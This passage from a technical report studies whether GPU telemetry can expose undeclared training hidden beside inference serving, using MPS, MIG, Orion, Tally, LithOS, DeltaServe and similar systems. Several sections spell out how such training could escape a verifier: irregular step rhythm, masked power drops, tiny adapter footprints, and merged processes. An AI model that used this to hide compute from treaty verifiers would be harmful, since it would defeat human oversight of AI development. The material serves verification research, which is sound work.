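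With the fastest software, the small program took a median of 36 microseconds per block under MPS and 41 under MIG. Across all the software tested, the medians for MPS and MIG were within about 10 percent of each other. Under time-slicing, the median was 502 microseconds. The kernels ran just as fast but had to wait for the GPU. Blocks arrived in bursts of three, and while the small program analyzed one block, the base station was processing the next. The first block in each burst took 703 microseconds and the last took 323, by which time the base station had finished.

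The extra half millisecond is therefore a wait that depends on what the other program is doing, rather than a fixed overhead of time-slicing. A decode step lasting several milliseconds would have to wait for several turns. The wait also makes timed test programs, which are nearly useless under MIG, useful to the verifier. A test program with its own context should slow down whenever another context is busy, but it wouldn't show what that context is computing, and a whole group of MPS clients would count as a single competitor.

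Schieffer and colleagues also used their H100 to compare the sharing methods by running seven copies of the same application at once. They tested Llama 3 inference, GPT-2 training and several scientific programs. Sharing the chip raised total throughput by about 40 percent on average, compared with running the copies one after another. Applications that already kept the SMs busy gained little or nothing. Time-slicing generally made the poorest use of the chip, which the researchers attribute to the overhead of switching. However, the seven copies were identical, so they competed for the same resource. Training and decode strain different parts of the chip, so they could overlap better than the identical copies did.

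Voigtländer and colleagues ran up to 12 copies of a small neural-network training job on one A100. Under time-slicing, the running time grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. Under MPS it barely grew, and 12 copies together achieved about five times the throughput. Reported utilization on the time-sliced GPU also rose sharply as they added copies, but the extra activity did not speed up the work, so reported utilization can be high even when a chip is poorly used.

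| Measurement | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per block of radio data (Villa and colleagues) | 502 µs | 36 µs | 41 µs |
| Memory bandwidth used by seven copies of Llama 3 (Schieffer and colleagues) | 35% | 52% | 58% |
| Memory taken up by contexts (Schieffer and colleagues) | 600 MB per process | 600 MB in total | 60 MB per process |
| Energy per training job on a full eight-GPU server (Voigtländer and colleagues) | 31 kJ | 14 kJ | 13 kJ |

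An operator who wants to run training on the same chip as a commercial service has good reason to prefer MPS to time-slicing, because MPS wastes less of the chip and delays replies less. However, MPS exposes the service to the training job's faults.

### One training step beside a stream of decode steps

The two timelines below are estimates based on the mechanism and assumed round numbers, not measurements. Suppose a 96 GB H100 serves an eight-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision. Each decode step reads 16 GB of weights, which takes about 5 milliseconds. An undeclared job on the same chip fully fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter model on batches of 4,000 tokens. At 400 trillion FLOPs a second, its forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and its backward pass takes 40. The optimizer update reads and writes about 28 bytes per parameter, which takes about 8 milliseconds.

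This example assumes that under time-slicing the two programs alternate in turns of 2 milliseconds, and it ignores the time spent switching. Under MPS, it assumes that the forward and backward passes overlap well with decode, so that each takes a fifth longer than it would alone. The optimizer update and decode both need the memory bandwidth, so the example assumes that they take twice as long while they overlap. Each letter stands for 2 milliseconds of the forward pass (F), the backward pass (B), the optimizer update (U) or decode (d).

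```
Time-slicing: 136 ms
chip      FdFdFdFdFdFdFdFdFdFdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdBdUdUdUdUd

MPS: 88 ms
training  FFFFFFFFFFFFBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBUUUUUUUU
serving   dddddddddddddddddddddddddddddddddddddddddddd
```

Both timelines contain one training step and 13 or 14 decode steps. Time-slicing doubles the time per token, from 5 to 10 milliseconds. Under MPS, a token takes 6 milliseconds for most of the training step and 10 during the update.

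Schieffer and colleagues recorded 500 to 650 watts for GPT-2 training alone on an H100. This example uses 650 watts for the forward and backward passes and assumes 400 watts each for decode and the optimizer update. It also assumes that under MPS, running decode alongside the forward and backward passes brings the chip to its 700-watt limit.

A power meter that averages over one second would read about 510 watts under time-slicing and 645 under MPS. Each reading would cover about seven training steps under time-slicing and 11 under MPS, so readings would hardly change from one second to the next. The average includes the extra energy that training uses but hides the order and length of the phases. A chip with no training would also average 510 watts if it spent 44 percent of its time on prefill at 650 watts and the rest on decode. To rule that out, the verifier would need to know how much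 prefill the declared requests required. The 645-watt reading would be harder to explain without training, because serving alone would need almost continuous prefill to reach it.

A current trace with one sample per millisecond would retain much more detail. Under time-slicing, the current would switch between high and low every 2 milliseconds for 120 milliseconds, then stay low for 16 milliseconds while both programs wait on memory. Under MPS, it would stay high for 72 milliseconds, then drop for 16. Either pattern would repeat with every training step. Schieffer and colleagues sampled power every 20 milliseconds, which would be too slow to separate the individual turns but might still show the drop.

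Real serving would disturb both patterns. Under MPS, a long prompt that arrived during the optimizer update could mask the drop in current. Under time-slicing, the current would still fall during training's turns, so a fast enough trace could show the update, but a slower one would average it away. Kimpson has tested time-sliced training of this kind on an H200.

Two serving programs can also take turns, one in prefill and the other in decode, so switching alone would not prove that one of the programs is training. The recurring optimizer update is better evidence, but its timing would vary with the traffic. With no requests to serve, training could use every turn and finish a step in 68 milliseconds, half the time it needs when serving is busy. A detector that looks for a fixed rhythm could therefore miss the training.

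## Orion and its successors: schedulers that run training in the gaps left by serving

MPS lets training and serving overlap, but the operator has little control over which kernels run together. If a long training kernel occupies the SMs when a customer's request arrives, the request has to wait. Researchers have built schedulers that decide, kernel by kernel, what may run. These schedulers give serving high priority and treat training as a best-effort job that gets whatever serving leaves unused.

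Serving can leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. *LithOS* (Coppock, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a week of data from an advertising service that Meta runs on H100s. Compute utilization averaged 27 percent and never rose above 40 percent. Peak traffic was 2.2 times the lowest level, and the service used small batches to answer quickly.

These schedulers matter to a verifier because they tie the timing of training to the customers' requests even more closely than time-slicing does.

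### How Orion chooses what to run

*Orion* (Strati, Ma and Klimovic, 2024) is based on the observation that most kernels use either the arithmetic units or the memory bandwidth heavily and leave the other partly idle. The paper tests this on an NVIDIA V100 with two kernels common in image models. A convolution used 89 percent of the chip's compute throughput and 20 percent of its memory bandwidth, while a batch normalization used 14 percent of the compute throughput and 80 percent of the bandwidth.

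A convolution kernel and a normalization kernel took 2.15 milliseconds when run one after the other and 1.52 milliseconds when run together. Two convolutions gained nothing from running together. Two normalizations gained only 8 percent, although each needed just 40 percent of the SMs, because they were waiting for memory.

Orion applies this finding to whole jobs. It first uses NVIDIA's analysis tools to profile each job running alone for ten requests or ten training steps. For every kernel, it records the running time, the number of SMs needed and whether compute or memory limits its speed. Orion labels a kernel "unknown" if it fits neither category.

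When the jobs share the chip, Orion's library intercepts their kernel launches. Each launch goes into a software queue for its job instead of straight to the GPU. A scheduler checks the queues continuously and follows four rules:

1. A serving kernel goes to the GPU immediately.
2. If no request is in progress, a training kernel may go too.
3. If a request is in progress, a training kernel may go only if it needs fewer SMs than a set limit and strains the opposite resource from the serving kernel. Unknown kernels count as compatible with everything.
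4. In either case, Orion holds back further training kernels while those already on the GPU add up to more than 2.5 percent of the time a request takes.

Orion needs the 2.5 percent cap because it can't interrupt a kernel that has reached the GPU. For a service that answers in 10 milliseconds, the cap is 0.25 milliseconds. However, the cap counts only kernels that Orion has already sent, so one long training kernel can still start and delay the next request. The default SM limit is the number of SMs on the chip, so a training kernel large enough to fill every SM has to wait until serving is idle.

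### Orion's results

Strati and colleagues paired five served models with five training jobs on a V100 with 16 GB of memory. On average, the 99th-percentile latency, the response time that only one request in a hundred exceeds, stayed within 14 percent of its level when the service had the chip to itself. When requests arrived at random intervals, training ran at 63 to 75 percent of the speed it had on its own chip.

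In one run, Orion scheduled two copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the same chip, one serving 100 requests a second and the other training. Average compute utilization rose from 7 to 36 percent, and memory bandwidth use from 10 to 47 percent. A verifier who knew the request rate could see that serving didn't account for this much activity. Without the request rate, 36 percent utilization wouldn't stand out, because a busier service could produce it too.

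The operator can trade response time for training speed by changing the cap. With ResNet-101 as the served model, raising the cap from 10 to 20 percent of the request time increased latency from 23 to 30 milliseconds and training speed from 8.7 to 9.75 steps a second.

Strati and colleagues didn't test large language models, because these leave little memory for a second job, but they suggest pairing decode with work that mostly needs compute. The serving cache also grows and shrinks with traffic, so a fixed division of memory wastes space. In *Colocating ML Inference and Training with Fast GPU Memory Handover*, Wang, Wang and colleagues address this with a system that shrinks the training job's share within a few milliseconds when serving needs more memory.

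### Tally and LithOS: dividing a kernel

Long training kernels are the main weakness of a scheduler that runs only whole kernels. In an example from *Tally* (Zhao, Jayarajan and Pekhimenko, 2024), a request to BERT, a small language model, takes 3.93 milliseconds on an A100. When Whisper, a speech recognition model, trains on the same chip, 5.6 percent of its kernels last longer than that. A scheduler that can switch only between training steps makes serving wait about 3 seconds. Switching between kernels reduces the wait to about 10 milliseconds, and switching partway through a kernel reduces it to about 0.3 milliseconds.

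A kernel can be divided because it consists of thread blocks, groups of threads that each run on one SM and normally don't depend on one another. Tally automatically rewrites training kernels in one of two ways. The first, slicing, splits a kernel into smaller ones, so a kernel of 16 blocks might become four kernels of four blocks each. The second launches a few workers that use a shared counter to take blocks one at a time and check a stop signal before each. When a request arrives, the workers stop, and the counter records where to resume. Tally times both versions of each kernel and picks the fastest setting that frees the chip within about 0.03 milliseconds.

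Unlike Orion, Tally runs training kernels only while serving is inactive. Zhao and colleagues tested 36 combinations of served models and training jobs, with the service busy half the time. Under Tally, the 99th-percentile serving latency rose by an average of 7.2 percent, compared with 345 percent under MPS and 252 percent under time-slicing. Tally rewrites the training kernels, which adds an average of 25 percent to their running time.

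LithOS lets both jobs run at once but controls which SMs each one uses. It assigns SMs in pairs, lends one job's idle pairs to the other, and cuts long kernels into pieces so it can take the SMs back quickly. It learns each kernel's running time as the jobs run, so it needs no profiling beforehand.

Coppock and colleagues tested it on an A100 with five served models and six training jobs, one of which fine-tuned Llama 3. They set the traffic so that serving alone would keep the GPU at about 80 percent utilization. The 99th-percentile serving latency stayed within 20 percent of its level on a dedicated chip, whereas under MPS it was nearly six times the dedicated level. Co-location is therefore practical even on a busy chip, although training has less capacity to use there.

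LithOS can also lower the chip's clock speed during work that is limited by memory, because slower arithmetic adds little time to such work. In separate tests, this cut energy use by 26 percent on average and raised 99th-percentile latency by 7 percent. The sharing tests ran with the feature off. If an operator used it, the power drawn by the same declared work would depend on the scheduler's settings, and a verifier would have to allow for that.

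### DeepShare: choosing and evicting partners

A cluster scheduler has to decide which jobs should share a chip. In *DeepShare*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a system that chooses pairs of training jobs to run together under MPS. They didn't test training beside serving, but their system monitors each pair through DCGM, which a verifier might also use.

DeepShare measures interference by the retention ratio

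ρ = t_shared / t_excl

where t_shared is a job's training throughput on the shared chip and t_excl is its throughput on a chip of its own. A statistical model predicts ρ for both jobs from DCGM readings that include SM activity, memory bandwidth and power. At least one of the jobs must be best-effort, and both predictions must reach a minimum. The baseline for this minimum is 0.7, and DeepShare raises it when many jobs are waiting or when either job's owner has received less than its guaranteed share of the cluster.

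Because interference can change during training, a monitoring program keeps reading DCGM for each pair. If either job's observed ratio stays below the minimum for three consecutive windows, DeepShare evicts the best-effort job. Wang and colleagues don't state how long a window lasts.

In a simulation based on real job records, DeepShare averaged 71 percent GPU utilization, compared with 55 percent for Lucid, an earlier scheduler that also shares GPUs. On a real cluster of 16 A100s, DeepShare shortened the average time to complete a job by 34 percent compared with sharing under fixed quotas.

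The prediction model explained about 90 percent of the variation in the retention ratio (R² = 0.902), so DCGM readings contain a good deal of information about how two jobs interfere. However, DeepShare's task is easier than a verifier's, because the jobs on the chip are already known and the model only has to estimate how much they slow each other down.

### A decode step and a training multiplication

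The example below uses the same two jobs as the earlier MPS timeline, with assumed round numbers. When each job runs alone, a decode step takes 5 milliseconds and a training step takes 68, including 8 for the optimizer update.

The scheduler follows Orion's pairing rule but splits training kernels, as LithOS does. Matrix multiplications of this size would otherwise fill every SM, so Orion's default limit would make them wait until serving was idle.

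With 32 requests in the batch, decode uses nearly all the memory bandwidth but only about 10 percent of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. The training multiplications alone would use about 40 percent of peak arithmetic and 20 percent of the bandwidth. Suppose each decode step takes 5.5 milliseconds when the two run together, and the multiplications run at half speed. Arithmetic use then rises from 10 to about 29 percent of peak. Serving completes about 22 decode steps in the 120 milliseconds that the forward and backward passes take.

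The optimizer update then has to wait, because it needs the same memory bandwidth as decode. The next forward pass can't begin either, since it needs the updated weights. Suppose a new prompt arrives 30 milliseconds later. Prefill is limited by compute, so the update can run alongside it and finish in 10 milliseconds.

| Serving activity | Training work allowed | Arithmetic use | Effect on training |
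|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 40% during the multiplications | A full step takes 68 ms |
| Decode | Multiplications | 29%, or 10% without training | The forward and backward passes take 120 ms |
| Prefill | Optimizer update | About 40% | Multiplications pause, and the update takes 10 ms |

The training step takes 160 milliseconds, so training runs at 43 percent of its normal speed. Average arithmetic use during the step is about 26 percent, compared with 12 percent for serving alone. Decoding a 200-token answer takes at most 1.1 seconds instead of 1.0. Under plain MPS, the same training step took 88 milliseconds, but each token took 6 to 10 milliseconds.

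### The rhythm of a training step

Under this kind of scheduler, training has no fixed period. In the example, the step took 160 milliseconds because a prompt arrived 30 milliseconds after the backward pass ended. If the prompt had arrived after 100 milliseconds, the step would have taken 230 milliseconds. A prompt arriving in the middle of the backward pass would also lengthen the step, because it would interrupt the multiplications.

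The scheduler also obscures the drop in power that normally accompanies the optimizer update. While the update waits, the chip runs only decode and looks like an ordinary serving chip. When the update runs, prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and the power high. This effect depends on model size. In Orion's tests with small models, most of the unknown kernels belonged to the optimizer update and were very short. Orion allowed these to run beside any serving kernel, so they did not have to wait for prefill.

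Under these schedulers, the forward pass, backward pass and update still run in order, because each needs the results of the one before. The chip also still has to do all the training arithmetic, and with Tally it spends extra time on it. A verifier is therefore more likely to find training by comparing the chip's total activity with what the declared requests require than by looking for a regularly repeating pattern.

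Changes in traffic could help with that comparison. Zhao and colleagues trained BERT beside a BERT service whose traffic varied over more than two hours. Training sped up when requests fell off and slowed when they returned, and it kept over 68 percent of its normal speed overall. If a chip stays equally busy while its declared traffic halves, other work is using the spare capacity. That work might not be training, since Orion, Tally and LithOS can also fill the gaps with inference that has no deadline, such as processing a large set of documents overnight.

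None of the papers on Orion, Tally, LithOS and DeepShare tests whether telemetry can reveal what kind of work shares the chip, and none includes a power trace of a shared chip. Tally's record of training speed under changing traffic comes closest, but it shows how many steps were completed over time, not when the phases within each step occurred. The loss of rhythm described here follows from the scheduling rules, and its effect on a real detector has not been measured.

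The schedulers collect more revealing data than a power meter does. Orion and LithOS keep a separate queue of kernel launches for each job. LithOS also works out where each batch begins and ends and numbers the kernels within it. Tally obtains the code of the kernels it rewrites. A cloud provider that ran such a scheduler could check each job's sequence of kernels for a backward pass and an optimizer update.

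As with the MPS records, this helps an outside verifier much less, because the chip's owner controls the scheduler. Orion's prototype also runs the serving job, the training job and the scheduler as threads in one process, so the driver's process list would show one entry for all three.

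## DeltaServe: fine-tuning inside a serving engine

Orion, Tally and LithOS schedule serving and training as two jobs, each with its own kernels. Co-serving systems instead merge part of the training into the serving engine, the program that batches customers' requests and runs the model on them. The forward pass of training then runs in the same process as the requests, with the same kernels and copy of the model.

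LoRA makes it possible to fine-tune inside a serving engine, because the frozen model can answer requests while an adapter trains on top of it. Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built DeltaServe, an add-on that lets existing engines do this.

### Spare capacity in production traffic

DeltaServe's main test uses a record of requests to a coding assistant run by Nutanix, a cloud software company that employs two of the researchers. Over a representative 20 minutes, the load averaged about 60 percent of the capacity Nutanix had provided. The same pattern held across six months of records.

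Other services may leave even more unused. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replayed a day of production requests to an eight-billion-parameter model on eight NVIDIA H800s. SM utilization averaged 18.9 percent and memory utilization 14.3 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Nutanix's 60 percent, because a service can reach the limit of what it can answer on time well before its SMs are fully busy.

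The spare capacity comes in short, irregular pieces. In a Microsoft trace that Gao and colleagues examined, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the day's average traffic. Within one five-minute stretch, the busiest second had 4.2 times the average for that stretch. Moving a whole GPU from other work back to serving takes tens of seconds, which is too slow for such bursts. DeltaServe instead decides before each engine step how much fine-tuning to allow.

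### Training samples as prompts

Because the forward pass of fine-tuning is so similar to prefill, DeltaServe can give the engine each training sample as a request that has a prompt but needs no answer. Fine-tuning proceeds as follows:

1. Before each step, DeltaServe's scheduler inspects the batch that the engine is about to run and adds as many training samples as the latency targets allow.
2. The engine runs one forward pass over the combined batch. Customers' tokens use the customers' adapters, and training tokens use an adapter reserved for training.
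3. Small functions inserted into the model's code copy the training tokens' activations into a buffer in GPU memory.
4. The engine drops the training samples before it generates any output from them.
5. Once the buffer holds 256 training tokens, a second process runs the backward pass and the optimizer update.

DeltaServe only requires the engine to support several adapters in one batch, as common engines already do. Chen and colleagues connected DeltaServe to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used engines, and to S-LoRA, a simpler research engine.

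DeltaServe saves little during the forward pass. For each training token it keeps only the vector that enters each layer, and it recomputes everything else later. The memory per token is

N_L × d × p

where N_L is the number of layers, d is the width of the model and p is the number of bytes per value. For an eight-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and two bytes per value, this comes to about 0.25 MB. The 256 tokens of one backward batch need 64 MB.

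The second process runs beside the engine under MPS. It reads the model, the adapter and the saved activations from GPU memory that the two processes share, without copying them. For each batch, it recomputes the missing activations, calculates the error and the adapter's gradients, and writes the new adapter weights into the shared memory. The scheduler admits no new training samples until this is finished, so the forward and backward halves of fine-tuning alternate.

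### Predicting and limiting delay

DeltaServe has two latency targets to meet: the time until a customer receives the first token, and the time between later tokens. To meet them, it predicts how long each step will take. For a step that includes any prefill, the prediction is

T ≈ α Σ(nᵢ + B_d)² + β(T_in + B_d) + γT_ft + εK + c

Here nᵢ is the length of the i-th prompt, T_in is the total length of all the prompts, B_d is the number of requests in decode, T_ft is the number of training tokens and K is the total size of the KV cache. The first term covers attention and grows with the square of the prompt length. The second covers the rest of the model's layers, the third covers saving activations, and the fourth covers reading the cache. The constant c is a fixed overhead. For a decode-only step, the formula reduces to β′B_d + ε′K + c′. DeltaServe estimates the coefficients by running synthetic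 batches before the engine starts serving customers, and keeps adjusting them during serving.

Training tokens also change how the engine runs a step. Engines normally record a sequence of kernel launches as a CUDA graph, which the GPU can replay after a single command. The functions that save activations can't run inside a replayed graph without major changes to the engine, so a step with training tokens has to launch its kernels one at a time. With small batches, the launch method changes the duration of a step by nearly a factor of ten, so DeltaServe keeps separate coefficients for the two modes.

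The scheduler compares the prediction with the time available. For a new request, that is

Δ = T_SLO − (t_now − t_arrival)

where T_SLO is the target for the first token. The interval between tokens sets a second limit, and the scheduler uses the smaller of the two.

Suppose the targets are 400 milliseconds for the first token and 120 for each later one, as in the A100 tests. A new request has waited 150 milliseconds, so its first token is due within 250. Other customers are partway through their answers and need their next token within 120, so the step can take at most 120 milliseconds. The scheduler predicts 45 milliseconds for the customers' work alone, then tries adding training samples, shortest first. The first sample raises the prediction to 75 milliseconds, the second to 95 and the third to 130, so the scheduler admits the first two and leaves the third for later.

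The backward pass needs a different control because it runs outside the engine's batches. The engine clears a shared flag before any step that contains prefill. The backward process checks the flag after every layer and pauses if it is cleared, so prefill waits for at most one layer of backward kernels. The backward pass continues during decode.

When no requests are waiting, the engine can also run steps that contain only training samples. If a request arrives during such a step, the engine abandons the step at the next layer and returns the samples to the queue.

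### Results on the Nutanix trace

Chen and colleagues ran Llama 3-8B on a server with four 40 GB A100s and trained a rank-16 adapter on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The adapter covers all the attention projections and has about 13.6 million parameters, or 0.17 percent of the model.

The DeltaServe paper compares its system with LLMStation, an earlier co-serving system, and with a split pool, in which three GPUs only serve and the fourth only trains. The tests used the Nutanix trace and two artificial one-minute workloads. The lighter workload has two-second bursts of 80 requests a second, and the heavier has four-second bursts of 120.

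| | Light bursts | Heavy bursts | Nutanix trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaServe's training tokens per second | 1,797 | 1,233 | 1,418 |
| Compared with LLMStation | 3.5 times | 2.6 times | 2.9 times |
| Compared with the split pool | 77% more | 21% more | 39% more |
| Requests on time, DeltaServe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Requests on time, LLMStation | 100% | 83% | 85% |
| DeltaServe's average latency compared with the split pool | 22% higher | 20% lower | 45% higher |

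DeltaServe met every target on the Nutanix trace, but customers waited longer on average because it deliberately trains in the time between when a reply could be ready and when it is due. Under heavy bursts, it was faster than the split pool because it could stop training and serve on all four GPUs.

DeltaServe's advantage over the split pool depends on how fast the dedicated fourth GPU trains. The reported percentages imply that it trained at about 1,020 tokens a second on all three workloads. In tests of FlexLLM, another co-serving system, a dedicated 80 GB A100 reached 3,800 tokens a second on a model of the same size, although with longer samples and a different adapter. With a faster training setup on the fourth GPU, the split pool might therefore have matched or beaten DeltaServe.

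Most of the added delay comes from mixing training tokens into customers' batches. On a single RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, Chen and colleagues tested a version that runs training forward passes only when the engine has no other work. Average latency was 2 percent higher than with serving alone, and training reached 507 tokens a second, compared with 934 for the full system. Slower replies are therefore weak evidence of co-serving, since more than half of the training speed remains available with almost no added delay.

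### FlexLLM and LLMStation

*FlexLLM* (Oliaro, Miao and colleagues, 2024) divides training into smaller pieces than DeltaServe does. It splits each training sequence into windows of tokens and adds one window to each step of the engine. The scheduler picks the largest window that keeps the step within its latency target. In the forward pass, training and customer tokens go through the same fused kernels.

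The backward pass is harder to split because each token attends to earlier ones, so the error at one token contributes to the gradients of the cached key and value vectors of every token before it. FlexLLM works backward through the layers and, within each layer, from the last window to the first, adding up these contributions. The backward kernels run on a separate stream, a queue of GPU work that can run alongside the serving queue.

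FlexLLM also saves memory during adapter training by discarding activations needed only for the frozen weights' gradients. This and related measures cut activation memory by 85 to 87 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model.

On four 80 GB A100s, FlexLLM trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B at 9,400 tokens a second while serving four requests a second, and at 7,200 while serving 20. At least 90 percent of requests met their targets. These speeds are five to seven times DeltaServe's on the Nutanix trace, but the tests differ too much to rank the systems. FlexLLM's tests allowed five seconds for the first token, compared with 0.4 in DeltaServe's, and used GPUs with twice the memory. Chen and colleagues criticize FlexLLM for rereading the whole model from memory for every window, but didn't include it in their measurements.

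*Resource Multiplexing in Tuning and Serving Large Language Models* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a third approach, LLMStation. Its modified version of PyTorch, the library that computes the gradients, lets the engine suspend a training pass and resume it later. In the published code, llm-db's *llmstation*, the operator sets how many pieces of a pass run before each pause and how long the pause lasts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the system can pause after every layer.

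According to Chen and colleagues, LLMStation admits fine-tuning only alongside decode, so each piece of fine-tuning work has to fit within the short interval between two tokens. DeltaServe can also add training samples to steps that include prefill, where the latency target for the first token allows more time. Chen and colleagues attribute part of DeltaServe's advantage to this difference and part to LLMStation's predictions, which don't account for whether a step replays a CUDA graph.

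### What still separates training from serving

None of the papers on these three systems tests whether telemetry can reveal the fine-tuning, so any judgment about detection is an inference from the systems' designs and reported speeds. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a related case, LoRA training diluted with other work.

The forward pass gives a verifier almost nothing to detect, because it uses the same kernels, weights and process as prefill. A power trace of 200 training tokens should look much like one of a 200-token prompt. However, a training sample lacks the decode that normally follows a customer's prompt. A verifier with a reliable record of requests could also look for more prefill than the recorded prompts would require.

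The backward pass is easier to distinguish in principle. For 256 tokens, recomputing the activations and passing the error back through the model takes about 8 trillion FLOPs. An A100 running at half its rated 312 trillion FLOPs a second would finish in about 50 milliseconds. Processing a prompt of roughly 500 tokens takes about as much arithmetic, so power alone might not distinguish the two. However, DeltaServe runs the backward pass beside decode and pauses it for prefill, so the chip would draw extra power when the engine has no prompt to process. To detect this, the verifier would need a fast power or current trace and request times accurate to a few milliseconds, but the operator controls the software that records those times.

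The optimizer update takes very little time, as in other LoRA training. At full memory bandwidth, an A100 can update the adapter's 13.6 million parameters in about a quarter of a millisecond, plus kernel launch time, compared with about 140 milliseconds for all eight billion weights. Decode can run at the same time and hide the brief drop in power that the update causes.

Memory readings are no better at revealing the training. The 64 MB of saved activations is less than 0.2 percent of a 40 GB chip, and the adapter, its gradients and its optimizer averages add about 0.2 GB. The memory set aside for the KV cache can easily vary by that much.

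The change in execution mode might be more visible. An engine that normally replays CUDA graphs would launch kernels one by one whenever a step included training tokens. Small batches would then take much longer, probably with brief gaps between kernels that a fast current probe could detect. But engines also run some work this way during ordinary serving. A different design could also save activations while still using CUDA graphs, so this is a clue to DeltaServe in its present form, not to co-serving in general.

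The separate backward process is the clearest software evidence. A cloud provider that controls MPS could see two clients where the customer declared one engine. FlexLLM instead runs its backward pass on a separate stream, which doesn't require a second process.

### How often the backward pass runs

At the reported speed of 1,418 training tokens a second, with 256 tokens per backward pass, the four-GPU server completes about 5.5 backward passes a second. A detector would have to find a pattern that repeats at roughly this rate.

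Chen and colleagues don't state whether each GPU counts its own 256 tokens toward a backward pass. They call the four-GPU setup replication, which suggests that each GPU runs its own copy of the engine and its own backward process. If so, and if the work is spread evenly, each GPU runs about 1.4 backward passes a second. If the GPUs instead combine their tokens, each could take part in all 5.5 passes a second, doing a quarter of the work in each. This uncertainty doesn't affect the single-GPU tests. DeltaServe on SGLang trained at 972 tokens a second on one RTX 5090, or about 3.8 backward passes a second.

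Rahman and Tajdari read the GPU's counters once a second, which is too slow to separate passes at any of these rates. Kimpson samples current about 200,000 times a second, which would be fast enough to get around 10,000 samples from a 50-millisecond pass, but the passes would still come at irregular intervals. In the tests, training nearly stopped during bursts of requests and sped up as the requests cleared, so the averages don't show the long gaps and busy stretches.

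Fine-tuning also adds little work in total. Including recomputation, it needs about 17 trillion FLOPs a second on each GPU on the Nutanix trace, or 5 percent of an A100's rated speed. Processing about 1,060 prompt tokens a second takes the same amount of computation. A verifier who wants to find the training by adding up the chip's work would therefore have to know the declared prompt load to within about 1,060 tokens a second or better.

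### Adapters, full models and reinforcement learning

DeltaServe can't pre-train a model, because customers are using the base weights and these have to stay as they are.

DeltaServe also trains slowly relative to the limits in proposed agreements. Processing 1,418 tokens a second takes about 4.5 × 10¹³ FLOPs a second across the whole server, not counting recomputation. At that rate, the server would take 70 years to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOPs for further training of an existing model. A thousand such servers would reach it in under a month, but an adapter of this size could store only a small part of the information in that much training data.

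Operators can train all of a model's weights beside inference if the training runs outside the serving engine. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning. Each GPU runs an engine that generates answers and, under MPS, a second process that trains on them. The optimizer data stay in the server's main memory, and the weights pass through the GPU a few layers at a time. For a 14-billion-parameter model on H100s, the training process needs a memory window of only 5.4 GiB on each GPU.

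The setup Yang and colleagues tested changes telemetry much more than DeltaServe probably does. On H100s, the units that multiply matrices were active 10 percent of the time during generation alone and 51 percent when training ran beside it, with little change in memory traffic. However, the server's CPU carries out the optimizer update, so the GPU skips the memory-bound phase that normally ends a training step. Yang and colleagues tested only the generation of answers for training, which can tolerate delays that paying customers might not.

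Reinforcement learning can use serving chips without training on them. Gao and colleagues built ROSE, which generates training answers on GPUs that are also serving customers, while a separate cluster updates the weights. Generating answers took over 70 percent of the time in the training runs they measured. The serving GPUs contribute to the training run but run no backward pass or optimizer update for a detector to find.

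## Dividing one power reading among partitions of an A100

A verifier who suspects that one of several programs on a chip is training would want separate readings for each program. Under MIG, NVIDIA's hardware provides these for activity and memory, but not for power. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, a January 2025 paper by IBM researchers, presents software meant to divide an A100's power reading among its instances so that cloud providers can report each customer's share of energy use and emissions. A verifier's task is harder because some of the work on the chip may be undeclared.

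### What the counters measure

NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines NVML's basic utilization figure as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel was running, over a sample period of between a sixth of a second and one second. A kernel that occupies a single SM for the whole period gives the same 100 percent reading as one that fills all 108 SMs of an A100. A busy serving chip may therefore be at 100 percent before anyone adds training.

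NVIDIA's other interface, the Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), gives more detail. NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines DCGM's activity metrics, including one for the tensor cores, which multiply matrices.

| Reading | Meaning | Per process | Per MIG instance | Whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVML utilization | Time with any kernel running | Yes, as a separate SM figure | No | Only without MIG |
| SM activity (DCGM) | Time an SM has work assigned, averaged over all SMs | No | Yes | Yes |
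| Tensor activity (DCGM) | Cycles in which the tensor cores are active | No | Yes | Yes |
| Memory activity (DCGM) | Cycles in which data moves to or from GPU memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Memory in use | Space that programs have taken | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power and energy | Electricity the GPU uses | No | No | Yes |

SM activity is a poor guide to what kind of work is running. An SM counts as active even while its threads wait for memory, so decode can keep SM activity high while doing little arithmetic. Tensor activity is more useful, since prefill and training consist largely of matrix multiplications.

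All the DCGM activity metrics are averages. DCGM reports them once a second by default and ten times a second at most. A tensor activity of 20 percent could mean that a fifth of the SMs worked at full speed for the whole second, or that all of them worked at full speed for a fifth of the second.

Short bursts of work between two readings still count toward the average. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVML's newer activity metrics come from counters that run continuously. Schieffer and colleagues used these metrics on their H100, where they are available for the whole GPU or for a single MIG instance. DCGM also has running totals of active SM and tensor cycles, according to NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*. A verifier can subtract an earlier total from a later one to calculate the average activity over the whole period,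 without taking readings in between.

NVML's basic utilization figure is unavailable under MIG, and NVIDIA's command-line tool shows "N/A" in its place. In *Dashboard fails to show utilization for nodes with MIG slice*, a post on the forum of the distributed-computing software Ray, a user reports that the utilization query fails on a MIG instance, while memory and process queries work. DCGM's display can also show "N/A", but according to NVIDIA's *Fields and Watches*, this may have several causes, including missing permission or a reading that hasn't arrived yet. A verifier therefore has to find out why a reading is missing before treating its absence as suspicious.

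NVIDIA's documentation still defines power and energy readings for the whole GPU. AMD's partitioned GPUs have the same limitation. According to AMD's *List of Available Metrics*, the first partition shows the GPU's power and every other partition shows zero, because the partitions have no power sensors of their own.

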